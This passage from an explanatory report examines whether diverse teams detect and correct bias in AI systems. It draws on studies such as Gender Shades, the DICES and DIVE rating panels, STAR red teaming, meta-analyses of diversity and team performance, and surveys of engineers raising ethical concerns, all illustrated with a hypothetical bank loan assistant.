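| A hundred models, r = 0.8 | 80.2 | 9.0 points | 6 points |

The correlations here are invented because the summary gives no values. Cowgill and colleagues say a second gender adds "equally predictive but uncorrelated information". Taken literally, "uncorrelated" means r = 0, which would cut the variance to 50. But models trained on the same skewed sample would probably share some errors.

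The benefit of averaging depends as much on the models being equally predictive as on their errors being uncorrelated. If the second model had a typical error of 14 points instead of 10 (a variance of 196 instead of 100) and the errors had a correlation of 0.4, the average would have a variance of 102, slightly worse than the first model's 100.

If one model underestimates women by ten points and another by two, the average of their predictions underestimates women by six. So if men's and women's models have the same bias on average, replacing a man's model with a woman's will on average leave the bias unchanged. Biases cancel only when some models overestimate women and others underestimate them. The experiment found no evidence of a difference between male and female programmers, so it gives little reason to expect that mixing them would make the predictions fairer to women.

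Averaging therefore does not surface bias. It works even if nobody notices the bias, whereas a team detects a bias only if at least one member sees it. After averaging two models, the bank would have a more accurate score but would still not know that its sample was skewed.

Few software teams would get even the gain in accuracy automatically, because colleagues usually build one model together. They may settle early on one person's approach, which leaves no second set of errors to average. To get the gain, the bank would have to ask two engineers to work separately and then combine their models.

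### Reminders and technical guidance

The reminder made the programmers' predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and four programmers' models predict 234, 248, 260 and 274. The average is 254, six points too low. If a reminder makes the programmers more careful, their models might predict 249, 252, 256 and 259. Each prediction is now within 11 points of the true score, but the average is still 254.

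Reminding people about bias probably encouraged them to check their work in general, without showing them what was wrong with the sample. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the reminder had reduced bias.

The technical paper covered methods that give more weight to people who are underrepresented in a sample. Suppose high scorers make up 40 per cent of women in the population but only 5 per cent of women in the sample. Counting each high scorer eight times and each of the other women about 0.63 times restores the correct proportions. The programmer has to know or estimate the 40 per cent figure, which may require help from someone who knows the population.

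Programmers who understood the paper reduced bias. Most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and overall this group built worse models than the group that received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated that people might misunderstand, ignore or misapply such methods. The summary does not show which of these made the models worse.

The success of the programmers who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the comparison between the four groups. The researchers could not assign understanding at random, and those programmers may have been better at the task anyway. Still, the result suggests that disciplinary diversity could help in a way the experiment could not test, because everyone worked alone and a confused programmer had no statistician to ask. On a real team, one colleague who understands the method might be enough, provided the others let her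 apply it.

### When the model is at fault

Even a good sample cannot remove model bias. Suppose that a fall in monthly income makes salaried callers 20 percentage points less likely to repay a loan, but makes no difference for seasonal workers, whose income falls every winter. The bank's simple formula must apply the same penalty to both groups. If 95 per cent of the records come from salaried callers and income falls equally often in both groups, the best single penalty is about 19 points, which is nearly right for salaried callers but far too high for seasonal workers.

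An engineer who thinks this is training bias might collect records until the groups are equal in size. The penalty would then drop to about ten points. Seasonal workers would still lose points for no good reason, and the formula would underestimate the risk for salaried callers. Income over the past 12 months, which the debt adviser asked for, would be a better input. An engineer who plots each group's errors separately could also see that the same penalty does not suit every group.

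Standard corrections for unfairness can also leave model bias in place. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023) describes a test of three common corrections on 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research found that an algorithm that guessed people's occupations from their biographies still depended on social norms about gender after the corrections. For occupations dominated by men, the algorithm relied on language associated with men and was less accurate when a biography lacked it.

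Comparing an algorithm's results for men and women can fail to reveal bias within one of those groups. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies 80 per cent of male surgeons and 80 per cent of female surgeons, but most of the women it misses describe their work in language more typical of women. A tester who checks only the two overall rates will pass the algorithm because they match.

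## Testing bias and who evaluates the system

An algorithm that fails to recognise some female surgeons can pass a comparison of men and women, and tests can miss unfairness in other ways too. The test set may leave out a group altogether, as when nobody who stammers takes part in the bank's test calls to its loan assistant. An average can hide poor results for a group that the set does include, such as the rural callers whose answers the speech recogniser gets right only 70 per cent of the time. When people judge whether an answer is offensive, those with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same insult. Testers may also miss problems in situations they don't think to try, such as calls made through a relay operator.

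Testers' backgrounds probably matter more when they decide which groups to record, what to try and what counts as harm than when they calculate error rates by group.

### Errors that an average hid

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a photographed face as male or female. They first examined two sets of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis programs. One was a US government set called IJB-A. Its creators had aimed for geographical diversity, but 79.6 per cent of the people in it had lighter skin, and only 4.4 per cent were women with darker skin.

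Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new set. The table shows the programs' error rates in spring 2017.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
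|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ misclassified 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, and nearly all of those it misclassified were women. Breaking the average down by skin type alone would have missed this.

The mix of people in a test set also affects the overall error rate. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12.1, and Microsoft's about 2 per cent instead of 6.3.

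Poor photographs do not fully explain the errors. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses, and they showed people with a wide range of skin types. In these portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

Buolamwini, who is Black, has said she took up the subject after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. Her experience revealed a problem, but she needed labelled photographs of many people to learn which groups such faults affected and how badly.

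### What the vendors did next

Raji and Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three vendors from the first audit released new versions within seven months. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 per cent, although their overall error rates were only 8.66 and 6.60 per cent.

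The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the three vendors to improve, since Amazon and Kairos could have read the same paper and run a similar test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the first audit didn't measure Amazon's and Kairos's programs, which may also have been improving. The three vendors also knew which photographs their critics would use, and better results on formal portraits don't guarantee better results on snapshots.

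The *Gender Shades* case shows that outsiders can surface a bias and that companies can then reduce it quickly. The paper does not describe the teams that built the programs, so the case leaves open whether more diverse teams would have found the bias sooner.

### A varied panel and in-house experts

People often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers usually pay raters, also called annotators, to judge answers, and often combine three to five opinions into one label. They use the labels to both train and test systems, so a harm the raters overlook may go unnoticed at both stages.

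Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited a much larger and more varied panel for *DICES Dataset*. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. After they removed 19 people for poor work, 104 remained: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Ages were less evenly balanced, with 49 of the 104 in the youngest group.

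Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the panel's majority in 34 per cent of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30 per cent of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4 per cent, or about 14 conversations.

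This result seems to count against the expectation that a varied crowd will catch what experts miss. However, the experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have flagged policy breaches that most users would not consider harmful. The majority rule also affects the comparison, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe would still count as safe. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement among the raters of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A large minority therefore probably disagreed with the panel's verdict on many conversations.

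### Who objects to an image

In *Whose View of Safety?* (July 2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues introduced DIVE, a similar collection for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the text prompts that had produced them, for harm to themselves and harm to others.

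The differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman rated harm to herself higher than a man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and white raters, at 0.57. For the youngest and oldest raters, the figure was 0.503, which is statistically significant only because the researchers had so many ratings. For harm to others, the three figures fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502.

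Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues imitated an ordinary safety check by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images tagged as biased, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, or about 5 to 6 per cent. White raters tended to pass 17 that the others flagged. These shares would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed on.

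The panel also flagged many biased images that trained policy raters and two automatic safety filters had passed. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged more than the panel, but the two studies combined their ratings differently. The DIVE researchers took the higher of each person's two scores and then the most common score for each image, which makes an objection more likely to count. They had no information on the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

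*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines the same ratings and the raters' written comments. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

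Everyone rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for women than for men. One possible reason is that women recognise insults to women. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images. The difference between women's and men's gaps fell only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.140. The result was similar when they removed 200 images about race or nationality and compared white raters with all other raters.

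These results are evidence against the idea that raters object mainly to attacks on their own group. Women may be more sensitive to disturbing images in general, or they may use the scale differently. In either case, adding women to a panel will bring more objections of every kind, but not necessarily special insight into sexism.

The rating form listed bias, sexual content and violence, but raters also used the comments to describe distorted faces that frightened them. Others distinguished between a picture and its prompt, and one wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A comment box can therefore capture concerns that the form's designers did not foresee, although a third of the raters left it empty.

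### Groups and individuals

Ratings from two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can differ more than the average ratings of two demographic groups. Recent studies have therefore tried to measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from demographic differences.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examined English and Spanish tweets that six people each had labelled as sexist or not. It found that the raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the labels, and that the content of the tweets mattered far more.

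Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found even less effect from raters' demographics in two collections of ratings for offensive or hateful comments. Once their statistical model accounted for each rater's habits, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

Accounting for each rater's habits matters because one person supplies many ratings. Suppose 20 women and 20 men rate 100 comments each, and one of the women calls almost everything offensive. A simple analysis would treat her 100 ratings as 100 independent pieces of evidence about women. Maurer and colleagues gave each rater a personal baseline, so she would count as one strict woman. They suggest that this difference in method may explain why an earlier analysis of one of the collections did find demographic differences.

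Some differences remained when Maurer and colleagues considered raters and wording together. In one collection, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. But the patterns varied considerably among the four collections they studied, so a team cannot assume that the attributes that mattered in one task will matter in the next.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found only a weak demographic signal in DICES but stronger ones in ratings of toxic comments and of doctors' conversations with patients. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites studies in which demographics explain a significant part of the disagreement, but also an analysis of eight datasets in which demographics explain only a limited part. *Beyond Consensus*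 (2026) warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's judgement from a group's average.

The composition of a panel can matter even when its average effect is weak. Suppose that five images in a set of 100 insult a minority in a way that other people rarely recognise. Members of the minority flag those five images 80 per cent of the time and the other 95 images 20 per cent of the time. Everyone else flags all the images 20 per cent of the time. Overall, the minority flags 23 per cent of the images and everyone else 20 per cent. An analysis of all the ratings might barely detect this difference, even though the minority's ratings are the best evidence that the five images are insulting.

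### How a majority vote can erase a warning

Including members of the minority on the panel may not be enough if the team decides by majority vote. The table shows the chance that more than half of a panel will flag one of the five insulting images, assuming people judge independently.

| Panel | Chance that a majority flags the image |
|---|---|
| Five people from outside the minority | 6% |
| Four people from outside and one from the minority | 15% |
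| Five people from the minority | 94% |
| 80 people from outside and 20 from the minority | Almost zero |

Enlarging the panel without changing its mix makes the problem worse. In the panel of 100, about 32 people would object, 16 from the minority and 16 others, and that number would almost never reach the 51 needed for a majority by chance. In a panel of five, a single objector could easily get the two extra votes needed by chance.

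The team could instead report the results by group, which would show that 16 of the 20 people from the minority objected. That is a much clearer warning than 32 of 100 overall. But the team could not act on every objection. If a panel has one person from each of 30 groups, and each person independently objects to 10 per cent of harmless images, about 96 per cent of those images will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

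Asking raters for their reasons can help separate a serious warning from a stray rating. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had two people rate each conversation and explain their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. These arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. The procedure preserves a lone objector's reasons, although the final judgement still depends on who the arbitrator is.

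### Who takes part in red teaming

STAR is a method for red teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harmful output. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model. Their instructions varied at random, and some were to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women.

Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. The two groups did not differ significantly in success, so sharing an identity with the target gave people no clear advantage in provoking the model.

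Group membership did make a difference when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For both rules combined, the paper's text gives 45 per cent for group members and 30 for outsiders, while its table gives 45 and 39. The separate results are a better guide, because neither combined figure for outsiders is consistent with their rate of 41 per cent on each rule.

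The explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's problematic statement. This supports using a mixed panel, since a panel of only members could miss some objections. Part of the numerical gap may still come from general strictness rather than knowledge of one's own group, as the DIVE ratings suggest.

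As in *Gender Shades*, analyzing one attribute at a time concealed part of the problem. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the model's failures by race or gender alone. When they considered both together, they found that the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women.

Instructions also influence which harms people find. Weidinger and colleagues grouped sample conversations from STAR and two earlier exercises by theme. About half of the STAR sample fell under three themes concerning racism, gender bias and hatred of demographic groups, compared with 15 per cent for an exercise by Anthropic and 7 per cent for one at the hacker conference DEFCON, where passwords and personal data were common themes. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different people and models, but it suggests that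 a diverse team may find few social biases if nobody asks it to look for them.

The time testers have also affects what they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers. Organisers used hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or other language models. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on harms that were easy to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts could explore a risk in more detail, but the choice of experts determined which risks received attention.

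Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on who should take part in testing exercises. They recommend asking how varied a team is and what blind spots it may have, but they don't specify an ideal mix. All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made fixes, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they were sufficient.

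### Fairness testing in a software company

Most software teams cannot recruit hundreds of raters. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, on projects such as the sign-language translator and the lipstick device, and found that they mostly improvised their tests. Data scientists and programmers did much of the checking, while professional testers mainly helped choose scenarios and compared how versions of a system treated different users.

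Some teams tested directly for unfairness. One participant's team introduced people with different skin tones and watched how the algorithm responded. The same participant described changing people's shirts, positions and hands in images. Other participants described generating artificial examples of people whose characteristics were missing from their data, which can fill a gap in a test set once someone has noticed the gap.

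Several participants had not tested large changes in conditions such as lighting. This could matter for fairness because, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out, cameras often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. A team might test a system on people with many skin tones in a bright office and still miss a fault that appears in a dim room.

Participants also relied on general measures such as accuracy, though one warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data is unbalanced. Others said they lacked clear measures or suitable tools. Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of fairness, but de Souza Santos and colleagues found that practitioners had few practical guidelines for applying them.

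Testers' backgrounds probably matter more when testing is improvised, because the test cases come from what the testers know. A standard list of groups and conditions to test would make the results depend less on who did the testing. But anything its writers overlooked could be missed in every project that used the list, so a company would need people with varied experience to write it and keep adding to it.

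## How discussion and power affect what a team acts on

When the bank's loan assistant hangs up on a tester who stammers, she has to tell her colleagues and persuade them before anything changes. If she speaks up only half the time, the team loses about half the benefit of having her. Even when she does speak up, her colleagues may listen and change nothing.

### Two processes in team discussions

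Research on teams describes two processes that affect what happens after someone notices a problem. In information elaboration, members share what they know, discuss it and use it to decide. For example, the tester reports that the line closed on her, a programmer looks for similar calls in the logs, and the designer remembers that the four-second limit came from a prototype. In social categorisation, members sort one another into "us" and "them". If the engineers think of testers as people who hold up launches, they may dismiss her report as the usual complaint, and she may say less at the next meeting.

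*Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2004 model in which diversity gives a team more knowledge to draw on, but bad feeling between subgroups keeps members from sharing and using it. The same mix of people could therefore help one team and harm another.

Knowledge can also go unmentioned when everyone gets on well. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it in a meeting. A fact that all five members know will come up 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but one that only the tester knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. Colleagues can also confirm a shared fact from their own experience, but they have to take the tester's word for something only she knows. An ordinary meeting is therefore most likely to miss the unusual knowledge that makes a diverse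 team useful.

### Diversity and team performance

The two processes have opposite effects, so the average effect of diversity could be small. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, including many in Chinese. They set out their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most appealing result. They also decided beforehand to treat a correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter, because it would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance.

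Demographic, cognitive and job-related diversity had positive average correlations with performance, all well below 0.1. The last column of the table shows each correlation as the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams also performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Diversity and setting | Average correlation | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
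|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| Any kind, in research and development teams | 0.058 | 51.8% |
| Any kind, where the result was creativity or innovation | 0.056 | 51.8% |
| The threshold for a correlation that matters | 0.100 | 53.2% |

"Cognitive diversity" in this research mostly means differences in education level or degree subject. Job-related diversity mostly means differences in length of service or function, such as marketing and engineering. Disciplinary diversity therefore falls partly under each heading. Differences in degree subject and function each had a tiny positive link with performance. The average link for differences in race and ethnicity was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

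Cognitive and job-related diversity were somewhat more strongly linked to performance when the work was complex, but demographic diversity was not. The links were also slightly more positive in countries where people are less accepting of unequal authority. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing authority helps different views emerge, but other differences between countries could also explain it.

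The researchers estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations behind these averages lie between −0.17 and 0.22, and they could explain little of the variation. Even the average for demographic diversity may be too high, because significant negative results seem to have been less likely to be published. The data also cannot establish cause. For example, success may give a company more money to recruit widely.

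### What performance leaves out

Team performance is an imperfect measure of how well a team finds bias. Suppose one team at the bank finds the four-second problem and delays the launch by two weeks to fix it, while another team misses it and launches on time. The second team would score higher in a study that measures output or punctuality. Most of the harm falls on the callers who get cut off, so it may never appear in the bank's accounts. Performance studies could underestimate the value of diversity in this respect.

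They could also miss it because of how they measure diversity. Most of the demographic results concern gender or age, and studies usually reduce a team's mix to a single number, which might not change when a colleague who stammers joins. Nearly half of the studies were of management teams, which seldom test a product themselves.

Diversity could also improve a team's performance more than its handling of bias. Wallrich and colleagues speculate that the positive link between gender diversity and performance may reflect companies hiring talented people whom others overlook. Such a team could write better software without noticing more bias. Team members also tend to agree that they want a product to sell, whereas a person who raises a bias may be asking them to miss a deadline for the sake of strangers. That request could meet more resistance than an ordinary suggestion, and a measure of sales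 would not detect the resistance.

Research on team performance gives a reason not to promise an employer that a more diverse team will do better work in general, but it cannot show that a particular colleague would miss a particular bias.

### Do diverse teams share more information?

Studies of the two processes give more direct evidence about whether a team would act on what one member notices. In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor combined 218 studies covering 37,192 teams to test whether differences in gender, age, ethnicity, education, function and experience increased information elaboration, social categorisation or both.

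Contrary to their expectations, they found that ethnically diverse teams shared and used slightly less information, with an effect of −0.07. This was the only significant link. The result is fragile because it comes from seven studies with 389 teams, and the 95 per cent interval for the simple correlation runs from −0.21 to 0.07. It is weak evidence that ethnic diversity harms discussion, but it does not support the hope that diversity automatically improves it.

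Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analysed 406 results from 38,304 teams in *It's about the process, not the product*. They too found no support for the expected benefit of demographic diversity, which is more information elaboration. Unlike Reineke and colleagues, they did find a harm, in that demographically diverse teams had more social categorisation.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Few studies directly measure whether colleagues think in terms of "us" and "them", so Reineke and colleagues mostly relied on signs such as low cohesion or commitment. But a team can also lack cohesion because its members resent their workload. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies and found that the measures often did not match the theory, and that most studies did not track how relations changed over time.

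Reineke and colleagues found that teams with more social categorisation shared much less information (a correlation of −0.58). Team members often supplied both measures, so someone unhappy with the team may have rated it poorly on each. Even allowing for this, social categorisation predicts poor discussion far better than a team's demographic make-up does.

Difficulty communicating may help a team. Wallrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that it forces people to spell out assumptions they would otherwise leave unsaid. A programmer who has to explain to a newcomer why the line closes after four seconds may realise that nobody had a reason for choosing that figure.

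### Conflict and psychological safety in software teams

None of the interviewees on the four Brazilian projects reported conflict connected with diversity, but a larger, anonymous survey of software teams found a link between the two. *The Double-Edged Sword of Diversity* (Verwijs and Russo, 2023) analysed answers from 1,118 members of 161 teams. Teams with a more even mix of men and women reported more personal conflict, while those with a wider range of ages reported being more effective. Differences in role or cultural background had no significant effect on conflict or effectiveness.

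Both links are weak. In the raw data, each pair of measures had a correlation of only 0.06, and the links became significant only in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. Personal conflict did not significantly reduce effectiveness. The survey provides little evidence about culture, because in most teams everyone came from the same region of the world. It had no question about ethnicity, partly because workers' representatives had objected.

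Psychological safety was much more strongly linked to how teams worked. It is the shared belief that members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without suffering for it. Teams one standard deviation higher in psychological safety scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on effectiveness and 0.64 lower on conflict. However, "effectiveness" meant members' own morale and their impression of how satisfied clients and users were. The same people also answered all the questions, so a cheerful team might have rated itself well on every measure.

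Verwijs and Russo expected psychological safety to make diversity more useful and less likely to cause conflict. They tested eight combinations of psychological safety and diversity and found no significant effect. This suggests that psychological safety helps teams regardless of how diverse they are. However, the study measured morale and client satisfaction, so it cannot show whether psychological safety helps a lone tester report a bias. In theory it should, because she has the most to lose by speaking and nobody else can report the problem.

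### What happens when engineers raise a concern

Even an engineer who feels safe to speak may lack the power to change anything. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. What came of a concern depended partly on how much of the employer's plans it called into question.

One engineer reported a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. Colleagues welcomed the report because there had recently been several serious crane accidents, and they traced the fault to a data-entry error. Another engineer suggested that a virtual-reality product offer different skin colours and one-handed operation, as a well-known competitor did. Her employer did not pursue the idea and told her that "nobody asked for it". An engineer at a payday lender objected to the business itself but thought it pointless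 to say so, since "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

The bank's four-second limit resembles the crane fault, because the bank also wants callers to finish. A request to accept keypad answers is closer to the virtual-reality case, because it would cost money and no client had specified it. The debt adviser's request to let low-scoring callers reach a loan officer is closest to the payday lender's case, because it works against the assistant's purpose. The type of bias may therefore affect the result as much as who reports it.

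Widder and colleagues found that money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives limited what engineers could do. An engineer whose visa depends on her job risks more by opposing a manager. If the bank recruits her from abroad for her different experience, her visa may make her less free to use that experience. The 115 participants, 80 of them men, had volunteered because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how often employers ignore engineers.

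In a survey by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). But regret can come after release, so the figure does not measure how many noticed a problem in time to raise it.

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about influence. Of the 217 software practitioners they surveyed, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues. About 61 per cent of these felt their employer valued their opinions on the subject. A quarter could rarely or never intervene, and 27 per cent said that telling senior colleagues rarely or never affected the product. Among those whose employers put deadlines first, 14 of 22 said this interfered with ethical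 considerations.

In the survey, women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions counted and to share them with senior colleagues. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had influenced the product. The survey cannot separate the effects of race, gender and place, because its two largest groups were 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, but its results seem to contradict the worry that companies ignore people from disadvantaged groups. A third of respondents lived in Africa, where a Black engineer will often belong to the racial majority at work. The results are therefore weak evidence about the experience of being the only Black engineer on a team in London or San Francisco.

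### Being the only member of a group

Colleagues may expect the one deaf or Black member of a team to speak for all deaf or Black people. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reviews earlier research on AI ethics work inside companies. Much of that ethics work falls to women and members of other under-represented groups, often as volunteers, and it rarely advances their careers. Some feel undervalued and burn out. The research covers ethics work in general and does not isolate the effect of being the only member of a group, but that person has no one else from the group to share the work with.

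Suppose the tester who stammers spends four hours of a 40-hour week answering colleagues' questions about speech. If her manager judges testers by the number of test cases they complete, she will look 10 per cent less productive than an equally able colleague, which would give her a good reason to stop mentioning what she notices.

Her team may also not accept her experience as evidence. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that AI ethics practices built around numbers can lead teams to discount lived experience. An engineer might ask the tester for the error rate among callers who stammer. If the bank has no recordings of such callers, nobody can calculate one, and the team may doubt her because of the same missing data that caused the bias. It would be better to treat her report as a reason to collect that data.

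Raising concerns about bias can carry serious personal risk. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, while she was trying to publish a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said that individual staff now worked within product teams. Someone who works on ethics within a product team is closer to the decisions but may report to the manager whose deadline she needs to question.

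Treating one person as a sample is a mistake, even if everyone respects her. The team has found a fault if the assistant cuts the tester off, but it has learned little if she gets through. An assistant that cut off 80 in 100 callers who stammer would still let her through 20 per cent of the time. She may also do better than most callers because she has heard the six questions dozens of times. Other people who stammer may need longer pauses than she does, or prefer a keypad.

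Her approval can even make matters worse if the team uses it to end the discussion. A manager who says "we checked with someone who stammers" may believe the problem is solved. The bank should act on faults she reports but not treat her silence or approval as proof that the product works for others.

### Working practices with evidence behind them

The experiments on judgement provide the strongest evidence for particular working practices. In them, accountability reduced anchoring, and having to agree with a partner improved accuracy. A bank could apply both findings by requiring the tester and the product manager to agree on the length of the pause and explain how they chose it. But the experiments did not involve fairness, and a tester might agree only because the manager has power over their career.

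The case for asking everyone to write down problems before a meeting is more indirect. In the earlier example, a fact that only one person knew had a 30 per cent chance of coming up. If the chair reads out every written list, the fact will come up whenever the person who knows it writes it down. This removes the disadvantage of being the only one who knows, though her colleagues can still dismiss it.

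In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. The studies link psychological safety with better communication, software quality and innovation, and report many ways to strengthen it. However, evidence that these methods work, or that any improvement lasts, remains limited.

Practitioners in *The Role of Empathy in Software Engineering* (2025) recommended encouraging empathy by giving developers a place to discuss difficulties without fear of judgement, bringing technical and business staff together, and telling stories that help developers relate to users' problems. These recommendations are worth testing, but they do not show that teams using them fix more faults.

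*Synergy from diversity* (2020) warns managers not to assume that recruiting a diverse workforce will bring benefits by itself. Team members have to work to combine their perspectives, and if they conclude that a launch should be delayed, someone needs the authority to delay it. In the patent research, women's presence made a difference only when they led the teams, so the bank has reason to consider who can approve a change as well as who attends the meeting. If only the product manager can move the launch date, he decides whether the tester's report delays it, no matter how many colleagues agree with her.

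## Ways to obtain viewpoints the team lacks

A team of eight cannot include every group its system affects. Rastogi and colleagues balanced their panel of image raters across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and eight people could represent at most eight of them. Those combinations also leave out disability, income and accent, which matter more for the bank's loan assistant.

About 1 per cent of adults stammer, so a team of eight people chosen at random has a 7.7 per cent chance of including at least one person who does (1 − 0.99⁸). The bank would need a team of about 230 to raise that chance to 90 per cent. It could deliberately recruit someone who stammers, but the assistant also fails relay callers, seasonal workers and rural speakers, and hardly anyone belongs to all four groups.

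The law can also limit hiring. Employers in the United States generally may not ask applicants about a disability before offering them a job, so the bank cannot keep interviewing candidates until it finds one who stammers. But it can invite people who stammer to test the assistant.

### Who works in AI development

Teams also recruit from a pool that is less diverse than the public. LinkedIn examined about 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). Women's share of executive posts at AI companies was lower, at 13 per cent, according to HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*.

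Figures like these differ partly because they cover different groups of people. WomenTech Network has compiled several, including the US estimate from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Women's share | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States, 2025 |
| 30.5% | AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 |
| 26% | People newly hired into AI roles, United States, 2025 |
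| 27% | People in AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries |
| 13% | Executives at AI companies, 27 countries |

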